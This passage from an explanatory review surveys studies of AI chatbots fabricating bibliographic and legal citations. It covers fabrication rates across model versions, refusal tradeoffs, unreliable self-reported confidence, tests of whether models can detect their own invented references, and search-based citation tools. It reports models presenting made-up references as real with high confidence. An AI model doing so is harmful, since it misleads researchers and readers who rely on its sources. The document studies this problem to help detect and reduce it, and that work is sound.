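| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 34.3% | 32.7% | 14.9% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 77.6% | 18.5% | 0.3% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 34.8% | 10.2% | 52.1% | 73.5% |

Fabrication of references by OpenAI's models fell sharply from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, hardly changed over the next 19 months, and then fell by more than half between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

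Accuracy in naming authors did not follow the same trend as finding real papers. GPT-4o found real papers about twice as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo but was much worse at naming their authors. The share of replies with both a verifiable paper and the right authors, calculated by multiplying the verifiable share by the share with correct authors, was about 13% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 14% for GPT-4o, 25% for GPT-4.1, 31% for GPT-5.2 and 52% for GPT-5.5. A test that measured only fabrication would have shown no progress between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, although that share more than doubled.

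A later release date doesn't guarantee better references. GPT-4o mini came out 16 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo but fabricated references 83.4% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the older model.

Claude Opus 4.6 named authors much more accurately than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the two found real papers about equally often and Sonnet 4.5 fabricated slightly less. The 95% confidence intervals for author accuracy, 67.7% to 88.3% for Opus 4.6 and 19.2% to 38.8% for Sonnet 4.5, are far apart, so luck with the passages is unlikely to explain the difference. Opus 4.6, the newer model, is clearly better for someone who copies references straight into a bibliography, but the two are almost equally useful to someone who looks up every title. The models belong to different product lines, so the gap in author accuracy can't be attributed to the five months between their releases.

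Haiku's results here look better than in Naser's audit, but the older model is Claude 3 Haiku instead of Haiku 3.5. Fabrication fell from 53.5% with Claude 3 Haiku to 32.7% with Haiku 4.5, while the verifiable share stayed at about 35%. Most of the drop came from refusals, and the rest from references to real papers without a working identifier.

The five models first released in 2026 did much better than the 21 earlier ones. Of their replies, 35.3% were fabricated and 31.8% were correct in every field, while the published figures imply about 59% and 12% for the earlier models. But both averages depend on which models were included. Mistral Small produced half of the 2026 fabrications, and without it the rate would be about 24%. The earlier group also includes several very small models, such as Ministral 3B.

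Fabrication rates changed less among the best models. Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had the lowest rate in the audit among models that declined fewer than 3% of requests. The rate for GPT-5.5, the best such model from 2026, was 14.5%, which is not meaningfully higher. The share of references that were correct in every field did improve in 2026, from 19.9% for Sonnet 4.5 to 48.1% for GPT-5.5 and 54.6% for Opus 4.6.

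### More references can mean more fabrications

A newer model can fabricate a smaller share of its references but still produce more false ones in total, because it gives more references. Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) found this in one of four pairs of open-weight models in *ResearchMath-14K*. Each model worked on 90 research-level mathematics problems without internet access. The prompts did not ask for a reading list, so the models brought up the references while working on the problems. A small language model extracted anything that looked like a reference, and an AI agent searched the web for each one.

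| Older → newer | References per answer | Fabricated per answer | Share fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 → V4-Pro | 4.9 → 57.8 | 0.5 → 11.6 | 10.2% → 20.1% |
| Kimi K2 → K2.6 | 1.9 → 60.0 | 0.1 → 8.3 | 5.3% → 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B → Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 → 36.7 | 1.4 → 7.7 | 21.5% → 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B → Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3 → 32.7 | 4.5 → 4.8 | 22.2% → 14.7% |

The share of references that were fabricated rose in two of the four pairs of older and newer models, barely changed in one and fell in one. The newer model fabricated more references per answer in all four pairs. The newer models mentioned 5.6 times as many references on average and fabricated 5.0 times as many. One fabricated reference was "A remark on the unique factorization theorem", which the model attributed to Neeman.

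Son and colleagues suggest that developers have trained newer models to search the web and support their claims with sources. Without a search tool, such a model may keep citing and invent the sources it would otherwise have looked up. They did not test this explanation, and acknowledge that size, training data and other changes could be responsible. If the explanation is right, a test without search could make a new model look worse than the product people use, which often has search.

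The result may not apply to ordinary requests for literature. The counts include references in the models' written reasoning, which users may never read, and longer reasoning has more room for references. The models also cited far less when the problems were easier, and hardly at all on AIME, a competition for school students.

### What else changes with the version

A newer model has usually been trained on later data, which can raise its score even if it is no better at recalling what it has learned. A paper from early 2024 may be missing from the training data of a model released that spring. A new model in 2026 could have been trained on the paper and two years of papers that cite it. Topaz and colleagues say they cannot separate this effect from greater ability. Researchers could partly separate the two by asking both versions only for papers published well before the older version's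 training data ended.

A new version could be much better than its predecessor at citing papers from 2023 but just as poor at citing papers from the last few months, which matters to anyone looking for recent work.

Versions can also differ in size, which companies often keep secret. The two models in the smaller Qwen pair are the closest in size, at 30 and 35 billion parameters, and the share of references they fabricated hardly changed between versions. In the larger pair, the size grew from 235 to 397 billion parameters and the fabricated share fell by a third. Two pairs are too few to show a general pattern, but some of the improvement between versions may come from the increase in size.

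A change in how often a model declines to answer can reverse a comparison. As a share of all replies, Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated far fewer references than Opus 4.6 (10.2% against 18.5%), but among the requests each model answered, it fabricated slightly more (21.3% against about 18.6%). The second difference is too small to show that Opus 4.8 is worse when it answers, but its lower rate across all replies came from declining more often, not from better recall.

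Settings may also change. Topaz and colleagues used the provider's default temperature for models whose temperature they could not set, and defaults differ between companies. In the test by Mobini and colleagues, a higher reasoning effort setting raised GPT-5.5's share of verified references by 6.5 percentage points without a change of version.

GPT-3.5 Turbo appears in the 2026 audit only because OpenAI still offered it to developers. Once a model is withdrawn, researchers have to rely on old results, and they can compare these fairly with a newer model's results only if they repeat the old prompts and checks exactly. Even then, the indexes they search will have changed.

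Even while both versions are available, testers may not know which one answered. Bernstein and colleagues could not see the exact snapshot behind ChatGPT-5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that when Anthropic's safeguards flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5 in the company's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch only in a separate log, so evaluators who read just the answers could attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5. Through the API, a flagged prompt produced a refusal unless the evaluator had turned on a fallback to Opus 4.8.

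Developers' own comparisons can change too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says its scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch.

### Whether the same references survive

Two versions of a chatbot can fabricate references at the same rate without having any references in common. No published study appears to measure directly how much of a reading list from one version the next would return. Pastucha and colleagues tested two generations of both ChatGPT and Gemini, but they compared the references' accuracy, not which ones the generations had in common.

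The closest evidence is Naser's comparison of the titles his models produced across all topics and runs. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano had the highest reported overlap, 0.540 on the Jaccard index, which means they shared about 70% of their titles if their lists were the same length. But these models are two sizes of the same generation, and both probably took most of their references from the same supplied lists, so the overlap may largely show that they chose the same papers from those lists. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, which gave many more references from memory, had an overlap of 0.312.

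Naser doesn't report the overlap between Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, but Haiku 4.5's overlap with each of the other nine models, including Haiku 3.5, was between 0.092 and 0.132. The two versions therefore shared at most about 23% of their titles, again assuming lists of equal length. Most pairs of models in the audit, including pairs from different companies, had an overlap between 0.15 and 0.25. By this measure, upgrading from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 changed the references more than switching between models from different companies typically would.

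Fabricated titles rarely recur, so they lower the overlap even if Haiku 4.5 still cites every real paper that Haiku 3.5 cited. If half of each version's references are fabricated and none of those recur, the overlap can't exceed 0.33.

A better measure would count only real references and compare the change between versions with the ordinary variation between runs of the same version. A researcher could send the same prompts twice to the old version and once to the new one. Suppose 60% of the real references in the old version's first set of answers reappear in its second set, but only 45% reappear in the new version's answers. The new version would then have repeated three quarters as many of those references as the old version did. Researchers need to collect both sets of answers from the old version before the company withdraws it.

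References that recur from one model to another are probably more reliable than the rest. Naser found matches for only 16.5% of the titles that a single model gave, but for 87.4% of those that two models gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. The supplied lists exaggerate the difference, because they led several models to copy the same real papers. His "5.8-fold improvement" is also measured against titles that only one model gave, which are the worst part of a typical answer. Of all the references in the audit, 58.3% had a match at his main cutoff.

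### Models from autumn 2026

The newest model with a published test of its references appears to be Claude Opus 4.8, which was seven months old by early December 2026. There seem to be no such tests of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The newest Google model in the biomedical audit is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from April 2025.

Developers publish broader measures of hallucination. Anthropic reports that hallucination was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but this result is not specific to references. OpenAI has an internal hallucination benchmark for GPT-6 Astra. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticise the system card for giving "barely any details about the evaluation" and omitting even the number of test items.

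The earlier results don't reliably predict how the newest models perform. OpenAI's fabrication rate barely changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and then fell by more than half in four months, while Anthropic's lowest rate came with a sharp rise in refusals. The autumn models may well give better references than any in the audits, but nobody has yet published measurements of their reference accuracy.

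## Whether models signal doubt about the references they give

A model could warn a reader about a false reference by expressing doubt, or by declining to give a reference at all. It could also answer correctly when asked whether the reference is real. Finally, its answers could vary between sessions, which an outside tester could measure even if each answer sounds certain. These signals don't always occur together, so a model that never expresses doubt may still correctly identify references it made up when asked about them.

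### Refusals

Most models rarely decline a request for a reference. Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models and got 24,518 replies, including 409 refusals and 13,580 fabrications. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of requests and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9%. The reason given in both cases was that the model could not supply reliable bibliographic details. Each of the other 24 declined fewer than 3%, and most never declined. Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" may be part of the reason. The study had no category for a reference given with a warning, so its counts may leave out some expressions of doubt.

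Opus 4.8's low fabrication rate of 10.2% is a share of all requests, including those it refused. Among the 47.9% of requests that it answered, the rate is 10.2/47.9 = 21.3%. Haiku 4.5 answered 85.1% of requests, so its rate rises from 32.7% to 32.7/85.1 = 38.4%.

If a model declined mainly when it would otherwise have fabricated a reference, the answers it did give should be unusually reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 can serve as a comparison because it almost never declined.

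| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 0.3% | 52.1% |
| Verifiable, share of all replies | 77.6% | 34.8% |
| Fabricated, share of all replies | 18.5% | 10.2% |
| Verifiable, share of answers | 77.8% | 72.7% |
| Fabricated, share of answers | 18.6% | 21.3% |

Opus 4.8's answers were no more reliable than Opus 4.6's. For every 100 requests, Opus 4.8 gave about 8 fewer fabricated references and about 43 fewer verifiable ones. It is the better choice only for someone who would give up five real references to avoid one false one. Someone who looks up every title would be better off with Opus 4.6.

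The two models may differ in what they can recall, so the comparison does not isolate caution. If Opus 4.8 knew less of this literature, its refusals may have prevented many fabrications. Researchers could test this by making it answer the requests it declined and checking those references separately. Declining may also have been the best reply to some requests, since most of the passages originally had a fabricated reference and there may be no paper that supports the text.

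The newest models may have less need to decline, at least in some fields. *NitiBench+* (2026) checked the sections of Thai statutes that 33 models cited from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Gemini 4 Argon invented one of its 3,692, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of its 4,940. Together, the 33 models invented 19,815 citations. Most of these named a law that is not in the statute book, and two small Nemotron models produced most of that group. The check only tested whether a section exists, so a real section on the wrong subject would pass. The counts can't show whether the best models knew the law thoroughly or left out citations they were less likely to get right. Invented sections are also easier to avoid than invented papers, because a statute has a short, numbered list of sections.

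### Stated confidence

Some of the most direct evidence on stated confidence also comes from law. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) reports asking three models in July 2026 which article of a data-protection law covers a given matter. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Half of the 120 questions concerned the European Union's GDPR and half Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, and each question had an Arabic and an English version. The instructions let the models answer that no such article exists or that they were unsure.

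On direct questions, the models named the right GDPR article 94% to 100% of the time, but the right Saudi article only 7% to 40% of the time. Their confidence was barely higher for correct answers than for fabricated citations, averaging 0.95 and 0.91 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 90 fabrications, 82 had a confidence of 0.8 or more.

Some questions had no correct article, and the right response was to say so. The models did this for 89.3% of such questions about the GDPR but only 50.0% of those about the Saudi law, the law they knew least. A model needs to know what a law contains before it can reliably say that something is missing from it.

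Free-tier limits ended the test after 372 of 720 planned answers, and only 55 of those 372 came from Gemini. Choosing one of 43 article numbers is also a different task from recalling a title and its authors. Even so, the result suggests that asking for a confidence score may be a poor way to sort references.

One explanation is that models learn how confident people sound as well as what people know. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's stated confidence may reflect learned rhetoric, and that users may trust a precise score too much even when scores are accurate on average.

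Adding cautious wording to the least confident answers may not help either. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) ranked answers by three measures of confidence: the average probability of the answer's tokens, a score that the model gave itself, and the probability it assigned to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The researchers then rewrote the lowest-ranked answers to sound uncertain. This worked no better than hedging every answer, which had only a small benefit, so the rankings did not seem to pick out the doubtful answers. The experiment did not involve references, but it suggests why "please verify these sources" at the end of a list is of little use, since the warning applies equally to good and bad references.

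### Asking whether a reference is real

Xu and colleagues asked each of their 13 models to judge 100 references from published papers, half of them valid. The models saw one reference at a time, with search and step-by-step reasoning switched on, and had to answer true or false with a short reason. The models' average accuracy was 38%, and Xu and colleagues conclude that models cannot reliably verify citations.

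That figure is below chance. A model that answers "true" at random with probability p gets a share p of the valid references right and 1 − p of the invalid ones, so it averages 50% across the two groups whatever p is. The 13 models got 30% of the valid references and 46% of the invalid ones right. Taken literally, this means that they could partly tell real references from false ones but gave the wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 27%, so reversing all its verdicts would make 73% of them right.

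Xu and colleagues don't explain how they scored replies that were neither "true" nor "false", so they may have counted them as wrong. If the models were only guessing, such replies would have to make up 24% of the total to bring the average down to 38%. But the models' ranking doesn't fit this explanation well. When writing references, Claude Sonnet 4 always followed the required format, while Hunyuan-A13B did so 63% of the time and UI-TARS 49%. Yet Claude came last as a judge, and the other two came second and third. Switching on search may have changed how well the models followed the format, so formatting errors can't be ruled out as a cause.

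The choice of references could also have caused this result. Xu and colleagues' hand-checked references included many real works that their program had failed to find, as well as invalid references that closely resembled well-known papers. If the test drew on these, the real references would tend to look false and the false ones real. The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked whether the title, authors, year and venue were all accurate, while the program had checked only titles. A model could therefore be marked wrong for correctly answering "false" to a reference with a real title but the wrong year.

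The 38% is therefore not a good estimate of how well models judge references in general. Only ERNIE-4.5 scored above 50%, and it reached 56% by calling 94 of the 100 references false.

*CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) reports a larger test with more believable results. In it, GPT-5.6 Luna and an open-weight model, OpenResearcher-30B, judged 3,356 references without search. The references came from an earlier benchmark, CiteAudit, and 467 of them were faulty. *CiteAnchor* also reprints CiteAudit's results for three other models. The last column of the table averages each model's accuracy on faulty references and its accuracy on good ones, so guessing scores 50%.

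| Model | Faulty references caught | Good references wrongly flagged | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26% | 2% | 62% |
| OpenResearcher-30B | 21% | 17% | 52% |

All five models did better than guessing, though OpenResearcher was only slightly better. They differed most in how readily they flagged references as faulty. GPT-5.2 flagged almost half of the good references, while GPT-5.6 Luna seldom flagged a good one but missed three quarters of the faulty ones. Luna judged 88.1% of the references correctly, only two percentage points above the 86.1% it would have scored by calling every reference good.

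Tong and colleagues examined 423 of the faulty references and could trace 252 of them to specific real publications. In 185 of those, only the author names were wrong. A model that recognised the title but overlooked a false coauthor would have failed on these, so it may be better at spotting completely invented papers than the table suggests.

Some prompts steer models toward weak tests of whether a reference is real. *HALLMARK*'s prompt, for example, told models to consider, among other things, whether the title was plausible, whether the authors were real researchers in the field, and whether any DOI looked properly formatted. An invented reference can easily pass all three tests, since a model builds it from plausible parts.

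### Comparing answers from separate sessions

In these tests, models judged references that other people or programs had written. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested models on references the models had generated themselves. They asked each of six models for five existing titles on each of 200 computer science topics, for 1,000 titles per model. A title counted as fabricated if a Bing search for it in quotation marks found no match. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99.

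The six models fabricated between 46.8% (GPT-4) and 76.7% (Llama 2 13B) of their titles. They are now several generations old, so these rates are of historical interest. The method is still the clearest example of how to detect uncertainty that does not show in a model's answers.

It works in three steps:

1. In three separate sessions, the tester gives the model one of its own titles and asks who wrote it. The temperature is 1, so the answers can vary.
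2. The same model compares the author lists in pairs and estimates how far each pair overlaps, from 0% to 100%.
3. The average overlap is the score, and the tester treats titles with low scores as probable fabrications.

For example, when asked who wrote "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", one answer was Gelles, Moitra and Sahai, another was Rao and Yehudayoff, and a third was Braverman and three others. No name appears in more than one answer, so the overlap is zero.

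Checking for a fabricated reference by asking repeatedly for its authors requires separate sessions. *This Reference Does Not Exist* (Byun, Vasicek and Seppi, 2024) summarises the finding that models tend to give a fabricated reference different authors in independent sessions but the same authors throughout one session.

Agrawal and colleagues compared this indirect test with asking the model directly whether the title exists. They asked ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. One version of the question also mentioned that a language model had produced the title, and another showed alternative titles for comparison. The idea of asking about authors came from police interviews, in which investigators question witnesses separately and ask open questions. A model can easily give the same false "yes" in several sessions, but it is less likely to invent the same three names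 each time.

The researchers measured each test by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen fabricated one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4, comparing authors gave 0.878 and the plainest direct question 0.887. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, comparing authors worked better than any direct question. Averaging the two kinds of test gave the best results for every model, but no version of the tests worked well for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models.

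GPT-4 could thus identify many of the references it had made up when asked about them, although it had just presented them as real. Agrawal and colleagues argue that such a model can be said to "know" when it is fabricating, and that developers might reduce fabrication by changing how models generate text, without retraining them. The direct questions support this argument better than the author comparison does. Conflicting author lists show an observer that the model lacks the knowledge, but the model cannot see its answers from other sessions, so it could be inconsistent without having any sign of doubt that it could report.

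The test fails when a false title strongly suggests particular authors. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. For an invented title on exploratory data analysis, the answer in two of three sessions was John Tukey, who wrote the classic book on the subject.

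Comparing authors across sessions can also cause the opposite error, rejecting real papers whose authors the model cannot recall. This could be common in newer models too, since some, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, often invent coauthors for real papers. If the invented names change between sessions, the comparison would reject many real papers. Agrawal and colleagues describe their tests as only partly reliable and too expensive to be practical, and note that checking a publication index would be more accurate.

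Semantic entropy applies the same idea to any kind of answer. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024, and Topaz and colleagues cite their work as one possible way to make refusals more systematic. A program asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "A. Kalai" and "Adam Tauman Kalai" count as one answer. In its simplest form, the entropy is

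H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten sessions all name the same author, H is 0. If seven agree and the other three each name someone different, H is 0.94, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A chatbot could decline whenever H exceeded some limit. But Hillier and Lieberman would have an entropy of 0, because the measure detects only disagreement. A false answer that never changes gets the same score as a true one.

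### Signals inside the model and in the text

With an open-weight model, researchers can look for doubt in the model's internal activity. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected about 108,000 references from nine such models and checked each field against OpenAlex. They then fed references from Qwen2.5-32B back into the model. For each field, they trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from the model's internal activity whether that field was wrong.

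Each probe worked well within its own field, with AUCs from 0.81 to 0.92, but performed close to chance on any other field, with AUCs from 0.46 to 0.59. For example, a probe that detected wrong titles did not help detect wrong authors. If this holds for other models, chatbots may have no single internal signal of doubt that they could turn into one confidence score for a whole reference.

The probes may also be picking up features of the text. The probe for years worked best at the second of the model's 64 layers, and it could have simply learned that recent dates are more often wrong. However, Chen and colleagues found that suppressing a small set of neurons linked to errors made the references more accurate, while amplifying those neurons made them less accurate. Suppressing random neurons did not have the same benefit, so at least some of the internal signal contributes to the errors.

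A reference's position in a list is also a clue to its accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy was highest for the first two references in a reply and then fell sharply. All nine models also gave a smaller share of real titles when asked for 15 references than when asked for five. For one version of Qwen3, the share fell from 55.2% to 34.4%. The models seem to start with the references they can reproduce best and continue after those run out, and the format doesn't show where this happens.

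Naser tried to detect fabricated references from their wording alone. He trained a classifier on 27 features, such as the number of authors, the length of the title and the year, and it reached an AUC of 0.876. On models left out of its training, its AUC averaged 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o mini. Only 5% of the references he counted as hallucinated contained "et al.", compared with 22% of the real ones.

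Part of this success may come from the lists of real papers that Naser supplied in one of his tasks. His free-recall prompt asked for every author's name, which discourages "et al.", while a reference copied from a list would keep the list's format. The classifier could then score well by recognising copied references, which are nearly all real. Testing it on free recall alone would show how much of its 0.876 score depends on them.

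### Keeping only the references that recur

Anyone can apply a simpler test by sending the same request several times and keeping only the references that recur. Naser calculated how the share of real references varied with the number of runs, out of three, in which they appeared, and with the number of his ten models that gave them.

| Where the reference appeared | Share real |
|---|---|
| In one of a model's three runs | 28.6% |
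| In two or three of its runs | 88.9% |
| In one model's answers only | 16.5% |
| In two models' answers | 87.4% |
| In three | 91.8% |
| In four | 92.1% |
| In five or more | 97% |

The supplied lists probably inflate agreement between repeated runs as well as between models, because a model choosing from the same list three times would often pick the same papers.

Naser does not give the results without the lists, but a calculation shows how much they could matter. Suppose that a share s of the references repeated across runs came from the lists and that all of those were real. The share of real references among the repeated ones from free recall would then be

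(0.889 − s) / (1 − s).

The filter's accuracy in free recall would be 78% if half the references came from the lists, and 56% if three quarters did. But his strict matching rule classed many real works as hallucinated, which lowers the measured accuracy. The true accuracy in free recall could therefore be well below 88.9% or close to it.

The filter probably helps even without the lists, because all 13 models that Xu and colleagues tested without them repeated valid titles more often than fabricated ones. How much it helps depends on how many of the original references were real and how often the fabricated ones recur. The table shows three hypothetical cases, each with 100 original references, in which half of the real ones recur.

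| Real at first | Fabricated at first | Fabricated ones that recur | Kept | Share of kept references that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 5% | 30 real, 2 fabricated | 94% |
| 60 | 40 | 30% | 30 real, 12 fabricated | 71% |
| 20 | 80 | 5% | 10 real, 4 fabricated | 71% |

The same filter gives a much worse list when the model has little knowledge of the topic, as in the last row. Readers therefore can't assume that a published figure such as 88.9% applies to a different subject or model.

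The filter also removes half of the real references in all three cases, likely the less familiar ones, since models recall famous papers most consistently. In Naser's audit, 28.6% of the references that appeared in only one run were real, and the filter would have removed them all. Filtering by agreement between models favours famous papers even more strongly, because several models must have learned the same work.

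Chatbots can omit even well-known papers from some replies. The most accurate configuration in the study by Pastucha and colleagues returned the right guideline in 58.7% of its replies. If each day's result were independent, the guideline would appear at least once in three days for 93% of topics, but at least twice for only 63%. Someone who kept only repeated references would therefore discard the right guideline for about a third of the topics where it had appeared.

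A filter that accepts references because they recur would also accept repeated fabrications, like the few that Perplexity gave the librarians in Ettien and colleagues' study. The filter also needs some randomness to work, since at temperature 0 a model may give the same fabricated reference in every run.

Errors also coincide more easily when there are few possible answers. In Alrajeh's test, the models wrongly cited Article 13 of the Saudi law 12 times and Article 7 ten times, on various questions. Two models may both name Article 13 only because they tend to default to it. Agreement on a long and unusual title is stronger evidence that the work exists, unless both models learned the title from the same mistaken source or, as with the operations research book, built it from the same famous one. In those cases, running the models again will not expose the error, but searching a library catalogue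 for the exact title probably will.

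## Chatbots that search before they cite

The benefit of letting a chatbot search is uneven, although looking for a paper before naming it ought to prevent most fabrication. Xu and colleagues found that switching search on had no consistent effect. The most accurate configuration Pastucha and colleagues tested used search, but got only 51% of its references right. Search gives the model real documents, but the model still chooses what to look for and which results to use, and it usually writes the reference itself.

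### From question to reference

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, studied how ChatGPT searches and then cites by sending 651 questions about home internet service through its API 13 times. The questions were commercial and the model, GPT-5.4 nano, was small, but the API returned both the search queries and the resulting pages.

ChatGPT turned each question into about four queries. It kept 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of the queries and a brand the user had not mentioned to 28%. The search tool then returned a ranked list of 26 pages on average, and ChatGPT cited about three of them. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. All 22,315 addresses it cited were in its search results.

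Chatbots that can search sometimes answer from free recall instead. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) repeated consumer questions in four AI search engines and found that only 42.2% of ChatGPT's answers cited any source. They attribute this to ChatGPT's tendency not to search when a question asks for a definition.

When a chatbot does search, its queries vary between runs. In a test by Chen and Koudas, two runs of the same question on the same day shared only 2.7% of their queries and 15% of their cited pages. The search tool can also return different results for identical queries. An appendix to *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a deep research model, reports noticeable differences when the queries were sent almost simultaneously, and larger ones after a week.

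A change in ranking can also affect which pages the model cites. Chen and Koudas gave models the same eight sources in different orders. ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers when it was listed first and in 43% when it was listed last, while the order made no difference to Gemini's model.

Finally, the model may mix search results with information from its training. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a report in which OpenAI's Deep Research cited a real paper on database queries but credited it to Kulkarni, who was not one of its authors. Kulkarni had written a different paper on the subject, which the report did not cite.

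### Errors in writing out the record

Rao and Callison-Burch tested this last step using BibTeX, a format many scientists use to store references. They switched on search in GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them the title and first author of a real paper, and asked for the BibTeX entry. The 931 papers came from artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Some were highly cited, some had few or no citations, and some appeared in 2025 or 2026.

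The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries had no errors. Most of the faulty fields were missing. Only 1.8% of all fields were fabricated, and 1.0% came from a different work or version. The table shows the percentage of correct fields for the three models combined.

| Field | Highly cited | Little cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 97.3 | 90.4 | 79.8 |
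| Title | 90.6 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Year | 98.7 | 88.3 | 67.0 |
| Journal or conference | 97.4 | 88.0 | 67.0 |
| DOI | 90.0 | 73.0 | 52.2 |
| Pages | 93.2 | 74.9 | 41.4 |
| All nine fields | 92.7 | 82.0 | 65.0 |

The prompt already included the title, and most title errors were small formatting differences. The author scores count only the first author's surname. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname, author accuracy across all papers fell from 90.7% to 79.6%, often because the model had shortened the list.

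The models searched for 97.4% of the entries, so a failure to search can't explain these errors. Consulting more sources didn't guarantee a more accurate entry either. GPT-5 typically consulted 50 sources per entry and Gemini eight, but Gemini got 83.4% of the fields right for recent papers and GPT-5 only 56.9%.

Rao and Callison-Burch argue that models often find the right paper and then rebuild its record from memory. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that the APIs don't show whether a model copied a field or recalled it. Their results also suggest another cause of errors. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026, although OpenAI dates the model's knowledge to October 2024, before either group. The researchers attribute this drop to search indexes that had not yet been updated to cover the newer papers.

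To correct the entries, they built a tool called clibib, which fetches a paper's record through software from the reference manager Zotero. In one test, GPT-5 and Claude could call the tool while they wrote. With its help, GPT-5 wrote 69.2% of its entries without errors, up from 46.1%, and Claude wrote 70.4%, up from 53.0%, although 4.8% of the fields that had been correct became wrong. In a second test, a program fetched the record after the model had written its entry, and the model then revised it. Across all three models, the share of entries with no errors rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of correct fields became wrong.

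The researchers credit the better result to separating search from revision. But the second test also made the lookup easier, because the program took the paper's DOI or web address from the benchmark's own data. In the first test, the model had to find it itself. A user whose chatbot has found the wrong paper has no such data, so the first test is the better guide to everyday use. In that test, the tool helped little with recent papers, where the share of correct fields rose only from 55.8% to 60.4%.

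### Copying the record directly

One way to avoid the mistakes a model makes when it writes out a record is to have a program fetch the record instead. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, built a tool that does this for DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The model searches DBLP, chooses a paper, and passes the paper's DBLP key to a program. The program fetches the record and saves it to a file, and the model receives only the file's location.

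Szeider tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 papers, using descriptions as loose as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". The table shows percentages averaged over three rounds.

| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes the record | DBLP, direct copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right paper, all core fields correct | 28.2 | 47.1 | 82.7 |
| Right paper, details or authors missing | 16.4 | 36.5 | 0 |
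| Right paper, false details | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong paper | 18.6 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| Not found | 30.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

With web search alone, Claude sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, for example changing Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad. With DBLP it made no such changes, but it left out details such as the DOI or page numbers in more than a third of its records. Direct copying fixed these omissions and almost nothing else. If every incomplete record in the middle column had been complete, 83.6% would have been correct, about the same as with direct copying.

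The zeros in the last column are partly a result of the design, because DBLP also supplied the correct answers, so an error in DBLP would have counted as correct. The comparison with web search is also somewhat unfair, since every paper in the test was in DBLP. A researcher in history or medicine could not expect DBLP to include every paper they need.

Direct copying does not help the model choose the right paper. About 16% of the results were the wrong paper, and these now had flawless records, so a reader who checked the DOI would find no error. Szeider expects fewer such mistakes when the chatbot can show the user several candidates and ask which one they meant, but the test did not allow this.

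### Whether the page exists and supports the claim

AI search engines and deep research agents mostly cite web pages, often with only a link. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that, across ten systems, the share of links that did not work ranged from 5.4% to 18.5%. The researchers looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the dead links with no archived copy, 3.0% to 13.3% of all links, as fabricated. The archive is incomplete, so some of these may once have led to real pages.

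By this measure, the two deep research agents together fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight ordinary models with search. Google's agent supplied 11,309 of the agents' 15,430 links and fabricated 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models, so the combined figure does not show that deep research causes more fabrication.

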